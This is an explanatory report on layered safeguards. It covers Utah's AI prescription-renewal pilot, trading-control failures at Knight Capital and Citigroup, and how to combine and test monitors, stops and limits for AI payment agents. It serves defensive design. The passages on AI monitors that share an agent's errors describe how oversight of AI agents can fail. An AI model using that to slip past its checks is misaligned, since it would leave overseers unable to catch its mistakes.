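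The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for Doctronic's AI prescription renewal pilot. In Phase 1, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase 2, physicians review renewals soon after the system issues them, and in Phase 3 they check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes Phase 2 as a 10 per cent sample, which would be a much weaker check. The pilot was still in Phase 1 after seven months.

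At first, the pilot could leave Phase 1 after 250 renewals in total, which is fewer than two per drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals, and the office must approve the move. Even if none of those 250 had a serious error, the rule of three would show only that the serious error rate is probably below 1.2 per cent. Up to 120 serious errors in the group's next 10,000 renewals would still be consistent with that evidence.

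### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. For 1,000 requests, the figures would be roughly:

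| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| Only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| Neither physician agrees | 22 |
| AI refers the case to a doctor, who agrees | 193 |
| AI refers the case, and the doctor finds this too cautious | 87 |

The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour. Only the cases that the first physician questioned got a second opinion, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the AI and the first physician made the same mistake, nobody else checked the case. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent evaluation, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other.

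Early in the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities, and the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. These findings come from an AI with a physician behind every decision, so they are weak evidence of how patients would fare in Phase 3.

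Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since many referrals were too cautious. Tuning would save patients time, but it would also change the system that physicians have been checking. The count of 250 should start again after any such change.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and later set up a joint working group with the board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to express concern and urge strong safeguards.

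The state had good reason not to suspend Phase 1, since the AI could not yet send anything to a pharmacy on its own. The board's objection is stronger against the later phases. It is also hard to defend leaving out the body that licenses the state's doctors until the system was live. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on the state's advisory group, is more favourable. She sees meaningful safeguards in the staged review and the referral of complex cases, according to Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

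Another dispute is about which patient information the AI can access. A pharmacy database lists a patient's medicines but may not show last month's kidney test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require access to the patient's health record, and the state's presentation lists improved requirements for records among its changes to the pilot. Without the record, a reviewing physician may miss the same problem as the AI, because both rely on what the patient typed.

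Responsibility is clearer than in many AI projects. A licensed physician's name is on every renewal, and Doctronic must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. Patients keep their right to sue. But in Phase 3, that physician may be held responsible for renewals that no doctor has read.

Utah is meanwhile moving on to riskier tasks. It approved three more health pilots in October 2026, and *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. An AI from Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the pilot needs at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians, and the AI must not have missed any rule that should have stopped it. Doctronic would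 fail that threshold on its 91 per cent figure and pass on its 97 per cent figure, so the state needs to specify which figure counts.

In these newer pilots, a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to physician review. This is a sensible fallback if enough physicians are available. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a month and physicians check a tenth of them at two minutes each. A pause would raise their workload from about 33 hours a month to 333. If the company cannot find those hours, requests will be delayed, which becomes unsafe for patients renewing a daily medicine once their pills run out.

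## Getting it approved and keeping it safe in finance

A trading firm can start using a new algorithm without a regulator approving it first. In the US and the EU, the firm tests the algorithm, sets its limits and reviews its own controls every year. Supervisors check later, sometimes only after a large loss. Aircraft and insulin pumps must pass a much stricter test before use, but financial rules specify what a firm must build more precisely than the EU AI Act does.

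The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers such access. The EU counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which supervisors call RTS 6. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

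### From the order to the exchange

Suppose a fund asks its broker to sell 100,000 shares that trade at £10. One large order would push the price down, so the broker's algorithm splits this *parent order* into 500 *child orders* of 200 shares and sends them out over the day. Controls act at several points:

| Where | Control | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the firm | Price collar | Blocks an order to sell at £1 |
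| Inside the firm | Maximum value and volume | Blocks an order for ten million shares |
| Inside the firm | Message limit | Blocks a flood of orders and cancellations |
| Inside the firm | Execution throttle | Disables a strategy that has run too many times |
| Inside the firm | Capital or credit limit | Blocks orders that together exceed what the firm or customer can bear |
| While orders are open | Real-time monitoring | Alerts staff to unexpected trading |
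| While orders are open | Kill function | Cancels every order that nobody has yet filled |
| At the exchange | Order-rate limits and price bands | Slow one firm, or pause one share |
| Across the market | Market-wide halt | Stops trading in all shares |

The EU regulation requires the first four controls on orders for every instrument. After a throttle disables a strategy, only a designated member of staff may switch it back on. The firm must also count each order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order. The US rule is more general and requires controls that prevent orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, orders with a wrong price or size, and duplicate orders.

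The EU regulation requires monitoring alerts to appear within five seconds of the event. The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor its trading. The kill function must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders "immediately", on every exchange. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention a kill function.

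Exchanges provide a further layer of control. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to have mechanisms to manage volatility and a policy on suspending members. The text on exchanges' duties reproduced by Better Regulation adds a limit on each member's orders per second and a kill function that the exchange itself operates, for example at the member's request. The kill function helps a firm whose own systems have frozen.

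For most of the trading day in the US, price bands stop the largest shares from trading more than 5 per cent above or below their recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Trading stops across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. If it reaches 20 per cent, the market closes for the day.

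### The firm as its own examiner

Under the US rule, a broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. This certificate is based on the firm's own periodic tests, according to the *Market Access Rule* page from FINRA, which oversees US brokers.

The EU regulation is more detailed. Before deployment, the firm must limit the number of instruments and exchanges the algorithm may use and the size of its orders and positions. Each year, the risk function writes a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. The firm must also show that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months.

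Self-certification lets firms change their algorithms quickly, which would be hard if a regulator had to approve each version. But it also means that the people who overlooked a hazard when they built a system may overlook it again when they review the system.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the fault back nine years.

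Knight's order router contained a function called Power Peg, which sent out child orders and stopped once they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted filled shares and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

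When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending child orders once a customer's order was filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which resulted in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

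From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Check on new code | Knight required no second technician and had no written procedure |
| Price limit | It did not apply to orders received before the opening, which included all 212 |
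| Position limit | The account that filled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders when it was exceeded |
| Monitoring | Senior staff saw the position grow, but the screen showed no limits, sent no alerts and lagged at high volume |
| Stop | Staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router |

The unconnected position limit was probably the most costly of these gaps. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second. A limit that low might also have halted the router on ordinary days, because the account held positions from several sources. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in step with positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading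 group's strategies, but not for the router.

Without a rule for disconnecting, staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Losses averaged $10 million a minute, so disconnecting first and looking for the cause later would have been much cheaper.

Knight reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned, which is the question a hazard analysis starts with. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error he did not notice, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

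Knight paid a $12 million penalty, the first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The fine was less than 3 per cent of what the fault itself cost the firm, so it probably added little to the firm's incentive to build better controls.

### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had several working safeguards between an error and the market, where Knight had almost none. They stopped most of a mistaken order on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the sequence of events.

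| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors internal trades hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | A trader who wants to sell $58 million of European shares types 58 million into the field for units of an index instead of the field for dollars |
| 08:56 | The system shows 711 warnings, the trader overrides them, and selling begins |
| 09:07 | The trader notices a position that makes no sense |
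| 09:10 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | An independent monitoring team e-mails the desk that is covering |

One unit of the index was worth about $7,684, so the trader had created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on an outside data feed that was down. The system therefore used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and continued.

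The warnings were badly designed. Only 18 of the 711 lines were visible without scrolling, and a single click dismissed all the *soft blocks*, the trading equivalent of soft limits on an infusion pump. The soft block on the basket's total value should have been the most useful, but it showed only that the total could not be calculated because market data were missing. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last confirmation box that did show the remaining value, about $196 billion.

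The *hard blocks* did better:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Together, these layers stopped about 94 per cent of the basket by value. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

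The algorithm also limited the damage, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. It spread the sales over the day, so Citigroup sold about $100 million a minute instead of offering everything at once. But at that pace, Citigroup would still have sold about $350 million in the three and a half minutes between noticing the problem and cancelling the order.

Citigroup had set its hard block on orders in a single stock at $2 billion. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000. The limit was about 12,000 times that, so it could catch only the most extreme mistakes.

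A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of the sales. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but London had none. Within two weeks, Citigroup added one there, set at $4 billion, and cut the limit for a single share to $250 million. The new basket limit would allow a mistake nearly three times as large as the sales of 2 May, so the firm still depends on its other layers of control.

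Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. This is an example of drift in a safety setting. On the day, the control suspended only eight orders.

The human monitors did not help. The covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. Its staff were calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor, adds that the independent team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total.

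### What a stop leaves behind

A kill function cancels orders but does not undo trades, so stopping orders keeps a trading firm safe only for a short time. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting purchases and sales together. Closing them quickly would have pushed prices against Knight, and waiting would have left it exposed to further price changes. Its final loss was about 7 per cent of the $6.65 billion.

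Stopping only one of two paired trades can create a risk. In May 2018, according to the PRA, a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares between banks through a matching purchase and sale. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part. The sale never went through, the purchase drove up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

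A firm's exit can also harm others. Many automated firms continually offer to buy and sell, and when they withdraw, sellers find fewer buyers. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a large automated sale of futures contracts helped set off a steep fall in US share prices. Many trading firms' systems then paused, as designed, because prices had moved abnormally. Each pause made sense for the individual firm, but together they removed so many buyers that some shares briefly traded for a cent.

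The EU regulation requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions. A sensible fallback would cancel all open orders and then accept only trades that reduce the firm's positions, at a limited pace and under a trader's control. If the firm suspects that its position records are wrong, it should stop those trades too until someone has checked the records against the exchange's.

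### Do market-wide halts calm selling?

A trading halt gives people time to find errors, raise cash and decide what shares are worth, but the prospect of one may make people sell sooner. If the index is down 6 per cent and trading will stop at 7, a fund that must sell that day has a reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In a model published in 2024, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing found that a halt rule can increase volatility and make prices more likely to reach the threshold.

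China's experience in January 2016 fits that account. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On both 4 and 7 January, the market reopened after the pause and fell to the 7 per cent threshold within minutes. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had to hurry.

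The US thresholds are further apart, and the results look better. The 7 per cent halt came into effect four times in March 2020:

| Date | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the day before |
|---|---|
| 9 March | −7.6% |
| 12 March | −9.5% |
| 16 March | −12.0% |
| 18 March | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that triggered the halt, but its fall never reached 13 per cent. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it.

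There is some evidence that very short pauses help too. During the flash crash, the futures exchange stopped trading in the main contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. Many simultaneous pauses in single shares can cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder to value funds that held paused shares.

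The evidence therefore does not show that halts generally calm selling or generally hasten it. Thresholds set close together seem dangerous, while the American design has not obviously done harm. Halts cannot replace a firm's own controls, since Citigroup's mistaken sale moved the European index by only about 4 per cent and Knight's trades moved individual shares.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

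The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but at some firms nobody was clearly responsible for those controls, compliance staff did not understand them well enough to challenge traders, or simulations left out many kinds of market stress.

The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, which are weaker evidence than an independent test. Knight's own assessment had also found its controls satisfactory. The FCA's follow-up relied partly on the firms' word too. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA asked two of the firms for attestations, formal statements that they have made or will make the required progress.

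The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) was less satisfied. After the crash of May 2022, it and national supervisors sent questionnaires to a sample of EU firms (ESMA, 2024). ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The two findings can both be right, because the FCA looked at a few specialist firms and ESMA at a broader group.

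Much of ESMA's advice would have helped Knight or Citigroup. ESMA advises firms to apply limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent. That check would have caught Power Peg almost at once. ESMA also advises firms to prevent traders from overriding a hard block or getting around it by splitting an order.

ESMA also recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order details. This might not have stopped the Citigroup trader, who could have typed 58 million into the same wrong field again. A better test would be to ask for the basket's total value in dollars and compare the answer with the system's figure. The briefing is not binding, so supervisors still have to enforce the older regulation behind it.

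### AI agents that trade, pay or lend

According to ESMA, some firms use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals. Conventional algorithms then act on those signals, often with no person involved. ESMA wants firms to consider the full range of signals when they set their limits. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

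Algorithmic trading rules still apply when a person approves each order, if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity. If an AI only points out an opportunity and a trader does the rest by hand, the trading is not algorithmic, but ESMA still expects the firm to have controls against mistaken orders. A firm that rents its algorithm must be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent. A company that rents a payment agent should demand the same right.

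The main reference on models for US banks was SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance document, until three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdraws 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, and is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

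The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". They also left out software that only follows fixed rules. If a bank ran the payment agent, the guidance would cover neither the language model nor the gateway that limits it, but it could cover a statistical score that ranks payments by risk. In a lending agent, the guidance could cover the credit score but not the language model that reads the application and acts on the score.

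| What the agent does | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | The algorithmic trading rules apply, including the kill function. The AI Act does not currently treat such trading as high-risk | The market access rule applies to the broker that sends the orders |
| Lends to individuals | The AI Act's oversight rules will apply from December 2027 if the agent assesses creditworthiness | The model guidance may cover the credit score, but not the agent |
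| Pays invoices | The AI Act's oversight rules generally do not apply | The model guidance does not cover the agent |

Other banking and payment law still applies to all three. A footnote in the US guidance says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools the guidance does not cover, as quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI. This leaves bankers to work out the hardest questions about agents on their own, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

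Leaving agents out is defensible if the alternative was to apply rules written for statistical models, which assume that a bank can validate a model before use and then monitor fairly stable output. But banks can already deploy agents, and the exclusion leaves their risk managers with no agreed standard to cite when a business unit wants to move faster. Until one exists, a bank could adapt parts of the trading rules for its payment agents, for example by requiring alerts within five seconds and a throttle that only designated staff can reset.

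## Combining the layers and testing them

A bank that gives its payment agent a spending cap, a drift monitor and an emergency stop has three layers of protection. Suppose each layer fails once in every 100 *demands* (occasions when it has to work). If the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a million demands (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But layers often fail for the same reason, which makes it much more likely that they all fail together.

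### What a shared cause costs

Reliability engineers estimate the effect with the *beta-factor model*, in which β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If each of n layers fails with probability p, and a common cause disables all of them:

**chance that all fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ**

With β at 5 per cent, the first term is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The second term is less than one in a million. The three layers therefore fail together about 500 times as often as they would if they were independent.

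| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers all fail | Three layers all fail | Four layers all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 15% | 1 in 640 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 670 |

Once layers share even 5 per cent of their failures, a third layer adds little and a fourth adds almost nothing. A less reliable layer adds more protection if its failures share no causes with the others'. If the third layer fails once in ten demands but independently of the first two, all three fail together about once in 17,000 demands. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) likewise recommends that AI safety research often favour techniques whose failures are less correlated over more reliable ones.

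Five per cent may be optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests values of 11 to 20 per cent for valves, detectors and sensors, where an industry handbook gave 5 to 7. The results varied widely between installations. They are also for groups of similar components, and a spending cap and a clerk have less in common. Comparable field data for the layers around AI agents do not appear to exist.

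### Where layers share a cause

A single bad data feed, such as the payment agent's PDF reader, can make several layers fail if they all rely on it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in robots, where a safety filter can repeat the planner's failure if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map. The remedy is to add a second source, such as the purchase order in the payment agent's case.

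If the gateway, the monitor and the stop program all run in one cloud account, locking that account disables all three. The stop program should therefore run from a second account with another provider. An outage at one supplier can also disable both the agent and its fallback, unless the fallback works without a language model. If the same tired team reviews payments, answers alarms and operates the stop program, someone outside that team should also receive the most serious alarms.

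A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share the agent's misunderstandings. Using another developer's model helps somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture. But that study and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

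Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about what one sentence implies about another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people chose, so some questions had no clear answer. Errors about a definite fact, such as an invoice amount, may be less correlated.

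For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

**both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of wrong payments independently, 1 per cent get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, the average measured for models' text answers, 3.25 per cent get past both. That corresponds to a β of about 27 per cent in the beta-factor formula.

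Gorbett and colleagues also compared pairs of models by their internal signals rather than their answers. With one method, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another, that share rose slightly. A company choosing a second AI checker should therefore consider its accuracy as well as its developer.

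### How one layer can weaken another

Layers can also interfere with each other when all of them work. A containment boundary that keeps correcting the agent can hide drift. Suppose the agent's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent and the gateway refuses three-quarters of the wrong payments. The error rate among outgoing payments then rises only from about 0.5 to 1 per cent. At the same rate of false alarms, a CUSUM chart that samples outgoing payments would need nearly five days to detect the change, instead of two without the gateway.

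The monitor should therefore examine the agent's proposed actions before the gateway acts on them, and count those the gateway refuses. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) treats a high intervention rate as a sign that a controller and its safety shield no longer fit together. A company must not lower that rate by loosening the limit. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety.

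People learn to dismiss alarms when they get too many, and each layer adds to the total. Five monitors that each raise four alarms a shift may seem reasonable individually, but a clerk who handles all five receives 20. One person should be responsible for the total and set a limit on it. If a new monitor would push the total over the limit, the company can merge alarms about the same event or replace a warning that people always obey with an automatic block.

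Approval steps can delay an emergency stop even if the company has exempted the stop from approval. If the stop and the approval system share a log-in service that asks for a manager's code at night, a clerk still cannot stop payments alone. The stop needs a separate log-in. It also has to cancel pending approval requests, or a manager who works through the backlog an hour later may release payments that the clerk wanted to hold.

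When an automatic stop happens at 3 a.m., the clerk who takes over will not have followed the events leading up to it. The fallback program should keep essential payments going while the clerk catches up. The stop program should also send a short account of what triggered the stop, which payments it froze and when the next one is due. The company can test this account by giving it to a clerk who knows nothing about the incident and asking what they would do first.

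Another conflict arises when staff have found drift but the repair needs approval as a change, because the faulty version may keep running in the meantime. While it waits, the company can narrow the agent's operating domain or switch to the fallback. In the longer term, the company can use run-time assurance to base its safety argument on the trusted parts. According to a theorem in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), retraining or replacing the model then needs no new safety argument, as long as the certified limits, the check and the fallback stay the same.

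*Who Improves the Robot?* is more cautious and calls for checking detection errors, delays and recovery together after the model, monitor or fallback changes. That seems wise, because a retrained agent may run into its limits far more often. Regulators also do not have to accept the theorem.

Sector rules and standards affect each of these conflicts differently:

| Conflict | Aviation | Medicine | Finance |
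|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections hide drift | Eases: the 2017 edition of ASTM's standard suggested treating repeated recoveries as a warning sign | Eases: US insulin controllers must record their commands, malfunctions and alarms | Eases: EU supervisors expect firms to count how often each control triggers |
| Alarms teach people to override | Eases, if adopted: EASA's framework calls for a workable human role, including alerting | May worsen: the US exemption for advice that doctors can review favours warnings over blocks | Mixed: EU firms must produce alerts within five seconds, but must also review false alarms in market-abuse monitoring every year |
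| Approvals delay the stop | Eases: at EASA's level 2, a person can override at any moment | Leaves a gap: the AI Act's stop requirement has no time limit | Eases: EU firms must be able to cancel orders "immediately" |
| A stop surprises people | Eases: EASA asks whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations | Eases: the standard for closed-loop devices requires a fallback mode | Eases: EU firms must train staff in their continuity plans |
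| A repair needs approval | Worsens: under the FAA's roadmap, each new version needs safety assurance | Worsens, unless a change control plan covers the repair | Eases: the firm approves the repair itself |

Finance can repair a system fastest, but a rushed repair can make losses worse. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses by hurriedly removing code from the servers where it was working correctly. The European Commission's trading regulation requires a designated person to review any material change before it is made, with larger changes reviewed in more depth. A firm has time for this review if it has already stopped the algorithm.

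### The test programme

Testing each layer separately may miss these conflicts, so the company must also test the layers together. Most tests should run on a copy of the system connected to a dummy bank. But the copy may differ from the live system in its permissions or network links, so a few tests should use the live system with very small payments. The FCA described a similar practice among trading firms, which sent small pilot trades to the market and examined them closely.

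Testers should begin by planting faults, because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents. Netflix developed the practice on its live systems, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) models its faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories and makes them permanent, transient or intermittent. The company could likewise shift the PDF reader's column permanently, for one minute, or on every twentieth invoice. The intermittent fault may be the hardest to find, because a repeat check will usually find nothing wrong. Passing such tests does not certify an agent, because public repositories contain only the faults that people chose to report.

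Tests should also include faults in the monitors. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) added noise to the monitor readings of an image-recognition system. At the highest noise level, costs rose by 11 per cent, but the lowest accuracy fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. A separate check stopped the system from operating normally when it could not verify that doing so was safe. If a monitor is noisy, most companies would rather it wasted money than failed to prevent harm.

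A company that uses two AI models to check payments can test them for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. For payments, the two claims could be that the invoice exceeds the order and that it does not. For text answers, this method detected between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors, so finding none does not prove that the models err independently.

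Next, testers should switch off one layer at a time, plant a fault and check whether the remaining layers keep the loss below £50,000. A drift monitor, for instance, may be too slow to replace a boundary. In some tests in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), a robot arm left its safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. Testers should also disable each shared dependency, for example by locking the cloud account, and list every layer that stops working.

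Stop drills work like the drills that measure clerks' response times, but they measure the time until the last payment in the bank's records. Some should include calls to the bank and the model vendor at night. The European Commission's regulation requires trading firms to test their out-of-hours contact procedures periodically, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time.

The regulation's yearly test at twice the peak load also covers the firm's controls, including the kill function. ESMA accepts that testing the whole trading process at this volume is complex and asks for a reasonable level of assurance. A similar test of the payment agent could involve pressing stop while the agent is making 80 payments a minute, the approval queue is full and several alarms are sounding.

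The drill should continue after the agent stops. Clerks should prepare a wage run by hand, using the records as the agent left them, and then restart the agent. Testers should check that the restarted agent pays no invoice twice. They should also check that its limits match the approved copy, because a restart can load old settings.

ESMA expects firms to test their trading controls before deployment, after major changes to them and after any event that suggests they are not working as designed. It also considers it good practice to test after every recalibration. A company can run a short set of automated tests after every update, including any vendor change to the model that the company detects, and repeat the full programme every quarter. If an AI model writes the tests, it should be a different model from the one that runs the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when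 one model builds, defends and tests software, all three stages share the same blind spots, so none is well suited to catching the flaws that fall within them.

### How often to test

The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a protection does not work when someone needs it. A method from SINTEF (2009), a Norwegian research institute, counts software and human failures towards it as well as technical ones. Many failures stay hidden until a test or an emergency. For example, the stop program's access token may expire without anyone noticing. On average, such a fault stays hidden for half the time between tests, so:

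**probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2**

Suppose the stop fails silently once every two years on average, and staff repair it as soon as a test reveals the fault. The formula gives slightly too high a result for long test intervals, so the table uses the exact calculation.

| Time between tests | Chance that the stop does not work when needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 21% |
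| Three months | 6% |
| One month | 2% |
| One week | 0.5% |

EU trading firms must test their continuity arrangements, which include shutting down an algorithm, once a year. In this example, a firm that tested only once a year would lack a working stop about a fifth of the time.

Frequent software tests help little if people are the weak point. If the clerk on call misses one call in ten, a stop that staff test monthly fails about 12 per cent of the time. Weekly tests would lower this to about 10 per cent. Keeping the monthly tests and adding a second person on call would lower it to about 3 per cent, if the two miss calls independently.

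Staggering the tests also helps. If two layers share a hidden fault that either layer's monthly test would reveal, testing them two weeks apart instead of on the same day halves the average time the fault stays hidden. Staff who find a fault in one layer should immediately check the others for it. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, likewise considers whether a deficiency could have affected every redundant component, and finds that this possibility often adds substantially to the risk.

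### What a clean record proves

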